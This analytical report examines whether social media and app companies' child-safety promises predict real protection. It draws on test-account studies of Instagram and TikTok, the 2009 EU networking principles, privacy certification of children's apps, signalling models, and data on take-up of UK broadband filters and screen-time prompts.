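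The dispute is mostly about whether to grade a feature against the wording of the promise or the feature's purpose. The 60-minute reminder in Teen Accounts keeps Meta's promise as worded, even though teenagers can dismiss it. i24NEWS reported that the researchers call dismissible reminders a "failure by design" because they were never built to stop a teenager who wants to continue. Both descriptions are accurate. A study of whether firms do what they say should grade against the wording, but parents deciding whether to rely on a feature need to know how well it serves its purpose. Publishing both grades would distinguish broken promises from those that were kept but offer little protection.

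### Safe defaults and removed functions

Judging by the features that succeeded, Edelson told Northeastern University, making the safest experience the default works very well. She said the same of removing a risky function for the youngest users instead of adding safeguards around it.

Her example of a safe default is Instagram's private setting for new teenagers' accounts. The child doesn't have to choose it, and software doesn't have to judge a stranger's intentions or a video's content. People also tend to keep default settings, whether these make them safer or less safe. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms insights report* notes that several of its earlier trials found this in both adults and children.

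Instagram could still improve the setting. Ofcom's *Adults and under 18s defaults trial technical report* cites the regulator's recommendation that services explain a protective default to children before they turn it off. In the 2025 tests, Instagram required a parent's approval before a teenager could switch to a public account, and that step worked, but Instagram did not explain the risks to the teenager or the parent.

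In the US, TikTok puts children who sign up as under 13 into a view-only version of the app. It has no comments, search or messages, so strangers can't message them there. Duffy reported that these children also can't try again on the same device with an older birth date.

But TikTok can pass a test of whether it removed messaging and still give young children a poor service. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025), in *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, examined the same version of the app and found that 83% of the videos they saw on its main feed were not directed at children, and some were inappropriate. The researchers also warned that children may prefer the regular app, where they face greater risks.

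The two lessons rest on few examples and don't fit well with the 2025 results, in which most default-on features had flaws. The successful defaults probably worked because they were simple. An account is either private or not, while a filter can be on for every child and still miss most of what it should catch. Many of the filters that failed in 2026 used fixed lists of blocked terms, which miss anything not listed. Good filters are possible, though. YouTube's search restrictions passed, and Béjar told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that even an hour of inventive searching on Google would not turn up suicide content.

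### How far to trust the tests

Both studies have ties to advocacy. The Heat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold technology companies accountable for child safety, supported both. Béjar, who used to work at Facebook and Instagram, told Hendrix that he brought in campaign groups because he believes only regulation will improve matters. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the sections of the 2025 study that call for new laws, and it does not endorse any legislation.

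Involvement of this kind could well affect which scenarios researchers choose, how severely they grade and how they describe the results. The 2025 study calls Instagram's safety features "substantially illusory", which is hard to reconcile with 17 working features. Such involvement is less likely to affect whether a message arrived. The researchers kept screen recordings and published their list of test questions, so Meta could contest individual results. According to Engadget, the New York Times reported in 2026 that it had replicated the study's findings, but Engadget did not say how many of the 86 results the newspaper repeated.

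The testers were also adults. Meta called a 2024 Wall Street Journal test "an artificial experiment" that did not match how teenagers use Instagram. In 2025, it told the Associated Press that the Fairplay study did not reflect how millions of parents and teenagers use the accounts, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. Snap said in 2026 that many findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass protections, and that people don't typically use the app that way.

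The objection that testers don't behave like ordinary teenagers is partly right. An adult looking for flaws will find more of them than a 14-year-old looking for friends. But some protections exist because a few people will try to get past them, and those protections are of little use if they fail when someone tries. The objection is stronger for content feeds, where what an account sees depends on how its owner behaves.

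Using real children would create a worse problem. Superbloom's *2026 the year we choose to protect children or fail them* argues that researchers cannot ethically expose minors to harmful environments for research. It favours small, diverse groups of paid, consenting young people, because broken features tend to become apparent quickly. Participants could, for example, try to find a setting without being exposed to harmful material. Researchers would then have evidence of which features are hard to find, instead of a guess.

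Results from test accounts may overstate how well the firms protect children. Testers register the accounts with a child's birth date, so the results leave out children who signed up with an adult's birth date.

The number of accounts a test needs depends on the claim. If a firm says that strangers cannot message a child, one message from a stranger is enough to refute the claim. If a promised feature doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret, because firms often introduce features gradually or show them only to some users. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of accounts, the chance that $n$ independent accounts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a feature active on half of all accounts, one test account has a 50% chance of missing it, while five accounts have about a 3% chance of all missing it.

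Successful tests need to be repeated too. If 20 new accounts are all private, the default could still fail on up to about 14% of accounts (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That limit assumes the accounts are independent, and 20 accounts that one team creates on similar phones in one city are not really independent.

Finally, apps change, so a result applies only to the version tested on particular dates. Between the two rounds of the 2025 study, Instagram closed the gap in its messaging rule. Its warnings about hurtful captions, which the researchers could not trigger in March, appeared in July. A firm that repairs a fault deserves a new test. Publication can also lead to repairs. The 2026 team told Instagram and Snapchat about the most serious faults before releasing its findings. This was right for children's safety, but later testers may be unable to reproduce those faults.

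### What the firms say, and what would settle it

Meta called the 2026 study "fundamentally flawed" and said that in most cases the study misrepresented features or gave no evidence. Meta also repeated, almost word for word, its three claims from 2025 about sensitive content, unwanted contact and time on Instagram at night.

These claims could be true even if every test result is correct. Suppose that, without a filter, ten of the 200 videos a teenager watches in an evening would be harmful, and the filter removes eight of them. A tester who sees the remaining two would report that harmful videos still get through, while Meta would report an 80% reduction. The 2025 researchers said they had not measured how often teenagers encounter harmful content. Meta could have answered them with figures but gave none in either reply.

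TikTok said that its teenagers' accounts have more than 50 preset safety features and that an internal review had confirmed they work as intended, but it did not describe the review. If the review tested features against TikTok's own specifications, it could have passed a search filter that blocked every term on its list, even if the list was short.

YouTube's reply was less relevant, because the study did not test parental controls. YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the accounts gave them confidence in their child's safety. Parents' confidence is also poor evidence that a feature works. In the 2025 tests of Instagram, nothing in a supervising parent's account showed that the teenager's account was receiving violent and self-harm material, so a parent could have felt confident only because they did not know about it.

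The firms already hold most of the data that would settle these disputes. Fairplay's study lists questions for regulators to ask Meta and other firms, and several of these questions are about points on which the two sides now disagree.

| Disputed point | Data that would help to decide it |
|---|---|
| Whether prompts against bullying appear | The exact conditions for each prompt, how many teenagers' comments met them, and how often the prompt appeared |
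| Whether reminders reduce time in the app | The share of reminders that teenagers dismiss, the share after which they close the app, and for how long |
| Whether adult strangers reach teenagers | The number of chats between teenagers and adults they do not follow, and who wrote first |
| Whether teenagers see less harmful content | Regular surveys of randomly chosen teenagers about the past seven days, from before and after each change |

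Acting on the first row would settle most of the argument about missing features within days, because Meta would only have to publish the conditions and let outsiders try again. The last row would take longer, and firms should publish the questions and anonymised answers along with the headline figure.

TikTok also said it would welcome helping the researchers understand how its app works. One useful way to help would be to agree with them in advance on the scenarios and passing grade for a retest. The researchers would then run the tests without telling TikTok which accounts they were using, so that it could not treat those accounts differently.

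## Comparing firms that promise with firms that do not

The 2026 study of four platforms gives only a hit rate for announced protections. The researchers did not look for protections that the platforms had but never announced, and they did not test firms that had announced nothing. A parent would need those comparisons to judge how well an announcement predicts a platform's protections.

### Hit rate, base rate and likelihood ratio

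For any one protection, a researcher can sort services into four groups and count them.

| | Test finds the protection | Test does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Service promised it | $a$ | $b$ |
| Service did not promise it | $c$ | $d$ |

Three measures follow from the counts:

- Hit rate: $a/(a+b)$
- Base rate: $(a+c)/(a+b+c+d)$
- Likelihood ratio: $\frac{a/(a+c)}{b/(b+d)}$

The top of the last fraction is the share of services with the protection that promised it. The bottom is the share of services without the protection that promised it anyway. To use the ratio, multiply it by the odds that a service has the protection, as they stood before anyone heard the promise:

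$$\text{odds after} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before}$$

If half of all services have private profiles for teenagers, the odds that a given service has them are 1 to 1. A promise with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A ratio of 0.5 lowers them to 1 to 2, or 33%.

### The European test of 2009

In February 2009 most of the large social networks in Europe signed the Safer Social Networking Principles, an agreement brokered by the European Commission. The principles recommended, among many other things, that under-18s' profiles be private by default, but each firm could judge which recommendations suited its service. The signatories then publicly declared what they did.

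Staksrud and Lobe (2010), in *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles*, compared those declarations with the services. In October and November 2009, 13 national experts tested 25 services from 20 signatories, using invented profiles of children and adults. One signatory, the Italian network Giovani, submitted no declaration, so only 24 services had claims to check.

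Fourteen services claimed that under-18s' profiles were private by default. The testers found this fully true of seven. On five others some personal information was visible to other users, and on two the profile was not private at all. Six services that had made no such claim had private profiles anyway. If a partly private profile counts as a failure, the table looks like this:

| | Private by default | Not fully private |
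|---|---|---|
| Claimed it | 7 | 7 |
| Did not claim it | 6 | 4 |

The hit rate is 7 out of 14, or 50%, and the base rate is 13 out of 24, or 54%. The likelihood ratio is $(7/13)/(7/11)$, or about 0.85. On these figures, services that claimed private profiles were, if anything, slightly less likely to have them than services that made no such claim.

But the result depends heavily on the five partly private services, all of which had made the claim.

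| Treatment of partly private profiles | Services counted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Not private | 24 | 0.85 |
| Not private | 25 | 0.92 |
| Left out | 19 | 1.6 |
| Private | 24 | 2.0 |

The second row is included because the total number of services is uncertain. Staksrud and Lobe's chart of default settings adds up to 25 services, presumably because it includes Giovani. The definition of "private" affects the result much more than this uncertainty does. The published totals don't help much with that definition, because they group a service that showed strangers a first name with one that showed them a school.

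Even the base rate depends on the definition. Out-Law News reported that 40% of the sites hid minors' details from all but friends and family. That matches the ten of 25 services on which testers found that only friends could see personal information, a stricter standard than the one that yielded 13 services.

The numbers are also very small. If these services were a random sample from a larger market, which they were not, the 95% range around 0.85 would run from about 0.4 to 1.7, so a promise could be anything from a clear warning to mildly reassuring.

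Claims about information for parents were more predictive. Testers found this information on ten of the twelve services that claimed to offer it and on seven of the twelve that made no such claim.

| | Information found | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed it | 10 | 2 |
| Did not claim it | 7 | 5 |

Here the likelihood ratio is $(10/17)/(2/7)$, or about 2.1. A parent could put the odds at 17 to 7, or 71%, before reading a declaration, and at 5 to 1, or 83%, after reading one that made the claim. The range of uncertainty is even wider than before, from about 0.6 to 7, because the denominator rests on two services. One plausible reason for the better result is that a page of advice is easy to write and hard to get partly wrong, whereas a private profile requires a firm to give up some of the openness that helps a social network grow.

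A third set of claims was entirely accurate but almost useless for predicting what a service did. All 13 services that claimed to tell users which content and behaviour they prohibited did so, although three of them used language that children would find difficult. Nine of the ten other services to which the question applied also told users. Someone who had not seen the declarations could therefore have guessed "yes" for every service and been wrong only once.

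### What silence means

All these ratios treat a service that did not mention a protection as one that did not promise it. Staksrud and Lobe warned, "Not stating does not imply not doing." The declaration form had open-ended questions, and firms generally under-reported the protections they had. Some wrote only that they used "many tools".

Under-reporting lowers the likelihood ratio. When a firm has a protection but forgets to list it, its service is counted in $c$ instead of $a$, which shrinks the numerator. If firms had advertised two of the six unannounced private defaults elsewhere and left them off the form by mistake, correcting this would raise the ratio for private profiles from 0.85 to about 1.1. A modern study should therefore search a firm's press releases, help pages and app text before recording that it made no promise.

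The opposite mistake is to give a firm credit for promising little. The testers also graded each service on whether it did what its declaration described, and by that measure the signatories appeared to do fairly well. After the evaluators merged two pairs of services, two services had excellent compliance, ten good, ten fair and none poor. One signatory, the Danish network Arto, wrote in its declaration that, because it had teenagers in mind, "we do not set profiles as private". *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles* (Lobe and Staksrud, 2010), a companion volume of site-by-site results, records that the tester confirmed this and rated Arto compliant on the principle that covers private profiles. Arto was honest, and a parent could learn something useful from its declaration, but could not tell from a high compliance score whether strangers could see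 a child's profile.

The European figures also can't show whether signing the principles predicted what firms did, because every service tested belonged to a signatory. They measure how informative the signatories' specific claims were. To evaluate signing, the Commission would have needed to run the same tests on similar networks that had not signed. Anyone assessing the 2024 generative AI pledge needs the same kind of comparison.

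### The retest in 2011

Testers returned to 14 of the networks between December 2010 and January 2011. According to the European Commission's *Only two social networking sites protect privacy of minors' profiles by default* (2011), several things had improved:

- Ten of the 14 sites answered a user's request for help, up from five.
- Twelve kept minors' profiles out of external search engines such as Google, up from six.
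- The safety information for minors was now fairly clear on every site that had any, though often still hard to find.

Default privacy was much weaker. Only Bebo and MySpace limited minors' profiles to approved contacts by default, and only Bebo, MySpace, Netlog and SchülerVZ prevented other people from contacting minors by default. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner responsible, said she was disappointed and would press the firms for a clear commitment on default privacy in a revised agreement. The drop from 13 of 25 services to two of 14 is probably not a real collapse, since the two rounds covered different sites and may have used different standards of privacy.

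Counts of answered requests also need care, because a firm can reply quickly without solving the problem. In *Results of the Assessment of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking*, Donoso (2011) described a test on Arto in which an invented girl reported two invented bullies. Arto would score very well on response time, since support staff replied within an hour and a half. They closed one bully's account, but that bully signed up again with the same email address, and nothing happened to the other bully.

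Arto had not changed its declaration since April 2009, but the declaration had become less accurate. It stated that profiles showed only basic information. In the first test, the visible details were a first name, a school and a picture. In the second, people without an account could see minors' full names, political views, relationship status and contact lists. Arto may have changed its site, or the second test may have used fuller profiles.

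It is tempting to credit the principles with the improvements. But networks that never signed might have improved as well, under pressure from the same newspapers and parents. The usual way to allow for this is to subtract the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{signatories after} - \text{before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{before})$$

The share of the 14 sites that answered requests for help rose by 36 percentage points. If the share among comparable non-signatories had risen from 30% to 55%, signing could explain at most 11 of those points. Nobody collected the figures for non-signatories, so the effect of signing is unknown. The calculation also assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the agreement, which is doubtful if firms signed because they were already planning improvements.

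EU Kids Online's *Principles for the safer use of connected devices and on-line services* (2011), an academic research network's response to a separate industry pledge, asked for much of what such a comparison requires: benchmarks for measuring progress, results for each company, and independent evaluation. The benchmark is the easiest of these to miss, because researchers can only measure the starting point before the firms begin to change.

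### Children's apps with a privacy certificate

Most studies that include non-members come from outside child safety, but one concerns children's apps. Developers can ask an organisation approved by the Federal Trade Commission to review their apps against the parental-consent rules of the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Developers that pass enter the law's "Safe Harbor" and face more lenient enforcement.

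*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) compared 237 certified Android apps with a set of 5,855 popular free children's apps. The developers in the larger set had also made a promise, because Google required them to declare that they complied with the law before it would list their apps in its family section. The study therefore tests whether outside certification adds anything to a firm's own promise.

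The researchers ran each app for ten minutes on a modified phone while software tapped the screen at random, and recorded which data left the phone. Since random taps cannot give a parent's consent, any location or contact data that an app sent was a potential violation. In a trial on 401 apps, the software missed 34% of the data flows that either it or a human tester found, while the human missed 20%.

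| What the app did | Certified | All children's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact data without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Sent details of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal location | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Sent identifiers to firms whose own terms ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Sent identifiers or other sensitive data unencrypted | 32.5% | 40.0% |

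Certified apps were worse on the first measure, about the same on GPS and email, and somewhat better on encryption. If we treat the larger set as the whole market, the odds that an app did not share location or contact data were about 20 to 1 for apps overall and 9 to 1 for certified apps. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.45.

Reyes and colleagues concluded that industry self-regulation "appears to be ineffective". Their own breakdown by certifier supports a narrower conclusion.

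| Certifier | Apps tested | Sent location or contact data |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 |
| Children's Advertising Review Unit | 66 | 1 |
| Entertainment Software Rating Board | 43 | 1 |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 |
| Integrity | 1 | 0 |

The share falls from 10.1% to 6.6% when TRUSTe's apps are excluded. It is under 2% for apps certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit and the Entertainment Software Rating Board together, well below the figure for all children's apps. The 24 TRUSTe apps came from only seven companies, so one bad practice shared by a few developers could account for much of the difference. Someone choosing an app would learn more from who certified it than from whether it is certified.

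The comparison has other limits. Most certifiers published no list of the apps they had approved, so the researchers found certified apps through web searches and may have missed many. The law has exemptions that the software could not detect. The comparison also did not adjust for app type, and a game with advertising has more reasons to send data than a drawing app without it.

### Seals, chemical plants and chief executives

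TRUSTe had faced similar criticism 12 years earlier over the privacy seals it issued to ordinary websites. Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard, checked more than 500,000 popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and looked for spam, spyware and scams. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reported that 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is again about 0.45. Almost 95% of sealed sites were fine, but a seal should still have made visitors slightly less confident in a site, which is the opposite of its purpose.

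TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe said that two of the four bad examples Edelman named had left the programme and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never held a seal and was on the member list by mistake.

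The mistake on the list matters because Edelman used the list to identify members. The complaint about SiteAdvisor is weaker. Harsh grading alone would raise the figures for both groups, so it could create the gap only if it affected sealed sites more. That could happen, because sites that sell things or register users have more opportunities to send spam and more reason to want a seal. But Edelman found that the difference persisted among complex commercial sites (*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, 2009). Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

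The most useful part of the 2009 paper compares TRUSTe with a rival seal, BBBOnLine, which had somewhat stricter requirements. BBBOnLine's members were slightly better than average. TRUSTe, by contrast, had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required any member to change its practices.

If members of a scheme perform worse than non-members, a comparison at one moment cannot show whether they were worse before they joined or became careless afterwards. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) followed US chemical companies over several years. The industry's trade association had made its members adopt Responsible Care, a code on safety and the environment, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the industry's reputation. Using public records of toxic emissions, King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than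 others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. During the study period the programme had no outside audits and no real penalty for falling short, so the finding may not apply to schemes that have them.

The best-known recent example is a statement signed in August 2019 by 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large US companies. They promised to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often than other firms in the same industries. Violation records also depend on how closely inspectors watch a firm, and they may watch famous companies more closely. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*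 (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said that the board of directors had not. A board that expected the statement to change the business would probably have wanted to vote on it, though a company already run that way might have seen nothing to vote on.

None of these schemes closely resembles a child-safety pledge, but they show that membership can be uninformative or even misleading in quite different industries, and that the result varies with how strict the scheme is.

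### Why worse firms join

Economists call this pattern adverse selection. When outsiders cannot see quality, an offer open to everyone may appeal most to those with something to hide. The standard example is the used-car market, where the seller knows whether a car is faulty and the buyer does not. Similarly, bad drivers have more reason than good ones to want generous insurance.

A firm with a poor record gains more from reassuring parents and lawmakers than a firm they already trust, so if joining is equally burdensome for both, the firm with the poor record has the stronger motive to join. The Safe Harbor scheme also offers lenient enforcement, which is worth most to a developer who expects to break the rules. Certifiers have little reason to resist, since the firms they certify pay them.

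Edelman offered two reasons why the public may keep believing in a worthless seal and firms may keep obtaining it. Some users learn slowly and judge a seal by the firms that held it years ago, so firms that join later benefit from the founding members' good reputation. Other users never learn, and a seal can stay profitable if there are enough of them. Parents of young children may be especially slow to learn as a group, because each year brings new parents who have not yet seen a promise fail.

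### When a promise separates good firms from bad

A promise is informative when it burdens bad firms so much more than good ones that the bad firms prefer to stay silent. Michael Spence gave the classic account of this kind of signaling in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can reveal ability, even if the student learns nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to earn.

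Two hypothetical game companies, Alder and Birch, are deciding whether to join a pledge to stop adult strangers from messaging children. Alder already blocks most such messages, while Birch makes much of its money from open chat. Joining costs either company £1 million in staff time. Alder would gain £10 million from parents' increased trust and would need to spend another £2 million to keep the pledge. Birch, which parents trust less, would gain £16 million but would need to spend another £20 million to keep the pledge. Birch could also join and break the pledge, but it would lose £40 million if caught.

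| Choice | Gain | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder joins and keeps the pledge | £10m | £3m | +£7m |
| Birch joins and keeps the pledge | £16m | £21m | −£5m |
| Birch joins and breaks it, with a 5% chance of being caught | £16m | £3m | +£13m |
| Birch joins and breaks it, with a 40% chance of being caught | £16m | £17m | −£1m |

When checks are rare, both companies join, and Birch profits more than Alder. If some firms don't join, they are more likely to resemble Alder, and the likelihood ratio drops below 1. Once the chance of detection passes 37.5%, Birch does best by staying out, and a pledge with the same wording identifies the safer company.

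In general, write $B_G$ and $B_B$ for what a good and a bad firm gain by promising, and $K_G$ and $K_B$ for what it costs each of them to keep the promise. Let $s$ be the cost of signing, $p$ the chance of detection and $F$ the loss that follows. The promise separates the two firms if

$$s + K_G < B_G \quad\text{and}\quad s + \min(K_B,\ pF) > B_B.$$

The first condition makes the promise worthwhile for the good firm, and the second makes it unprofitable for the bad firm, whether that firm keeps its word or breaks it. To deter Birch, the cost of the pledge must fall mainly on firms without the protection. If the pledge also required a £5 million donation to a children's charity, Alder's profit would fall to £2 million, but with rare checks Birch would still make £8 million.

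Vague wording lowers $p$, because nobody can prove that a firm broke a promise to give teenagers "peace of mind". Naming an outside checker raises $p$, and a contract or settlement raises $F$. Meta's 2024 announcement of Teen Accounts included no outside checker or specific penalty, so most of the deterrent had to come from test accounts, the press and general consumer-protection law. A default-on promise also tends to distinguish firms better than an opt-in one, because a firm like Birch can spend almost nothing on a setting that few children will find, but closing off open chat for every child by default threatens its income.

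Checks have to be accurate as well as frequent. Suppose the inspectors in the example wrongly fail Alder one time in five. Its expected penalty would be £8 million, more than the £7 million it stood to gain, so it would not make the promise either. Promises about filters carry this risk because filters let some harmful videos through even when a firm has done careful work. If firms had to pledge to remove all such videos, honest firms would face penalties along with careless ones. They could instead pledge to keep such videos below a stated share of what children watch, a target that honest firms could meet and outsiders could check.

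## Measuring whether children use the protections and are safer

A protection can pass every check with a test account and still make little difference to children, either because few of them use it or because it has little effect on those who do. Researchers can test for this by measuring how many children use the protection, how much time they spend in the app, how often they see harmful content, and how often abuse is reported.

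### Take-up of opt-in tools

Take-up is the share of eligible children or parents who use a protection. Jurors in the Oakland trial saw internal Meta documents on the take-up of two opt-in Instagram tools. According to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026), 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break and 8.7% used Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night.

Meta had published a far higher figure in December 2021, when Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set Take a Break reminders in early tests kept them on. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* explains that the two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. If 20 of every 1,000 teenagers turn the reminder on and 18 leave it on, 90% of those who tried it keep it, but only 1.8% of all teenagers have it on. Mosseri admitted in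 court that Meta had not disclosed the lower figure.

The trial also produced two explanations for the low usage. "Most teens didn't want it," Mosseri testified, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, said that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app. In *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, Ortutay (2026) reported Volichenko's account that his team did not get approval to turn Take a Break on automatically for younger teenagers because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. If he is right, Meta's leaders expected many teenagers to leave the reminder on, whether from preference or inertia. Meta made it the default for teenagers in 2024, and Mosseri said usage had improved significantly since the early figures.

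Few parents used the tools meant for them, either. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the US and that about 200,000 parents used its Family Center, or one parent for every 100 teenagers. Social Media Today quoted a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of those parents had changed any settings. On these figures, fewer than one teenager in 100 had a parent who had changed a setting. Supervision was new at the time, and some parents may have wanted only to see what their child was doing. But Mosseri could not recall in 2026 whether Meta had ever published the share of teenagers' accounts with parental controls.

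Even high take-up would not show that supervision helps. *Zuckerberg grilled in court over social media harms on teens* (Perez, 2026) reports that Meta's own research indicated supervision could not prevent compulsive use. Fewer bad experiences among supervised teenagers would not prove that supervision works either, because parents who set it up probably also talk to their children more about what happens online. Their children might have been safer than others even without the tool.

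### What a default did to home internet filters

The clearest evidence on defaults comes from UK broadband. In July 2013 the four largest providers agreed with the government to offer new customers household-wide filters that block unsuitable websites. The first column below comes from Open Rights Group's *Ofcom report shows consumers don't want filters*, and the second from ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). The columns cover different customers, so they do not show a trend for any one provider.

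| Provider | Take-up among new customers, 2014 | Take-up among all customers, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |

Sky moved to the top because it changed its filter's default setting. A year after the filter's launch in November 2013, only 3% of Sky's existing customers had switched it on, according to Advanced Television's *Sky Broadband Shield now default* (2015). In January 2015 Sky began emailing customers who had joined before the launch. Its rivals contacted their customers too, but Sky turned the filter on for anyone who did not reply. The account holder could change the settings or turn the filter off the first time someone tried to open a blocked site. Sky (2015) reported that 70% of the customers it had contacted used some form of filtering and 62% used parental controls. At BT, which asked customers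 to choose, take-up among existing customers was 5%.

BT and the other providers serve as a comparison group, and ordinary differences between their customers can't explain so large a gap. According to Benjamin (2016), speaking in the House of Lords in *Online Safety Debate*, Ofcom told a parliamentary committee that "default-on does drive take-up", though it also said the data set was small.

A pre-ticked box had a weaker effect. TalkTalk's take-up rose from 20% to 36% after it pre-ticked the "yes" option. By 2015 all four providers pre-ticked the box for new customers, according to ISPreview, yet only 8% of BT's new customers ended up with the filter. They still had to answer an on-screen question, and most unticked the box.

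Sky's 70% also needs breaking down. Of every 100 customers it contacted:

- 61 had the setting for age 13, the default.
- One had a stricter setting.
- Eight had the "18" setting, which blocks malware and phishing but little else, according to the comparison site Choose.
- Thirty had turned the filter off.

The 62% is therefore the better measure of protection for children. It is a weak measure of parents' engagement, because nobody knows how many of the 61 had thought about the setting. At least 39 of the 100 made a choice, and 38 of those 39 chose less filtering.

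Take-up rates also count all broadband customers, many of whom have no children at home, so 100% was never a sensible target. Surveys of parents avoid this problem. The share of parents of 5- to 15-year-olds who said they used their provider's filter rose from 21% in 2014 to 26% in 2015 and 31% in 2016. But only 58% of these parents knew in 2016 that such filters existed, so some whose provider had switched one on may have said they didn't use one.

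None of this shows whether children saw harmful material less often. The government asked Ofcom to examine how providers offered the filters "rather than assess the effectiveness", according to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures*. About a quarter of parents who used a provider's filter thought their child could get round it. Only 6% of 12- to 15-year-olds said they knew how to use a proxy site or a virtual private network, the usual ways round a filter, and 1% admitted having done so. This suggests that fewer children could get round the filters than parents thought, though ISPreview doubted that children would always answer honestly.

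### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a default 60-minute daily screen time limit for under-18s. It works as a prompt, because teenagers can easily bypass or disable it. Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and its complaint drew on internal documents about the prompt. The state had tried to black out these passages, but reporters could still read the text underneath, as Kentucky Public Radio's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024) explains.

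According to the complaint, TikTok ran an experiment in which teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. The complaint is one side's account of documents it selected. Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) assumed the allegations were true in letting the case proceed, and TikTok denies liability.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok chose three measures of success for the prompt, none of which was reducing teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok also planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.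 A 10% cut would have been about 11 minutes a day, seven times the drop that TikTok found.

TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and listed default screen time limits among the safety features it said it had launched voluntarily. The 10% rule may have been fairly ordinary, since firms often decide in advance how much lost usage they will accept from a new feature. But if the complaint is accurate, TikTok limited how much the prompt could reduce usage without setting a minimum reduction it had to achieve.

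An average can also hide a useful effect. Average use would fall by 1.5 minutes whether every teenager stopped 1.5 minutes earlier or 3% of them stopped 50 minutes earlier and the rest ignored the prompt. The second result would be useful, especially if those 3% had been losing sleep. To show which had happened, TikTok would have to publish the change separately for light and heavy users, along with the number of teenagers in the experiment and how it assigned them.

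A test account would have shown the prompt appearing on time, and because it was on by default, nearly every teenager TikTok recognised as under 18 would have had it switched on at first. TikTok kept its promise and take-up was high, but teenagers' behaviour barely changed.

Measuring time in one app can also miss use that shifts to another. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta had a commercial reason to argue this, because it was urging TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits, but the claim is plausible. If a limit cut a teenager's time on Instagram by 40 minutes a day and the teenager spent 30 of them on TikTok, Meta could truthfully report a 40-minute reduction even though total use fell by only ten. A study of time limits therefore needs to measure use across the whole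 phone, and preferably sleep too.

### Share of views and share of children

Meta publishes estimates of "prevalence", the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Such shares are usually tiny, but they can be consistent with surveys that find many children see harmful content.

Meta cited a similar percentage in response to a test of Instagram by young people. A spokesperson told a Star Tribune columnist that, even if one accepted the testers' judgement, they had found only 61 sensitive items, less than 0.3% of the content they would have seen. That implies a total of more than 20,000 items.

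If a share $r$ of views is of harmful posts, and those posts are spread evenly, the probability that a child who sees $n$ posts sees at least one harmful post is $1-(1-r)^n$. The table assumes a child sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week.

| Harmful share of views | Harmful posts per child per week | Children who see at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 4.2 | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.7 | 50% |
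| 0.01% | 0.14 | 13% |

At Meta's upper figure of 0.3%, almost every child would see something harmful each week. Ofcom found that 73% of UK children recalled harmful content within four weeks. On the same assumptions, a prevalence of only 0.023%, or about one view in 4,300, would produce that result. The 73% survey figure is some 3,000 times the 0.023% prevalence figure, although both describe the same feeds.

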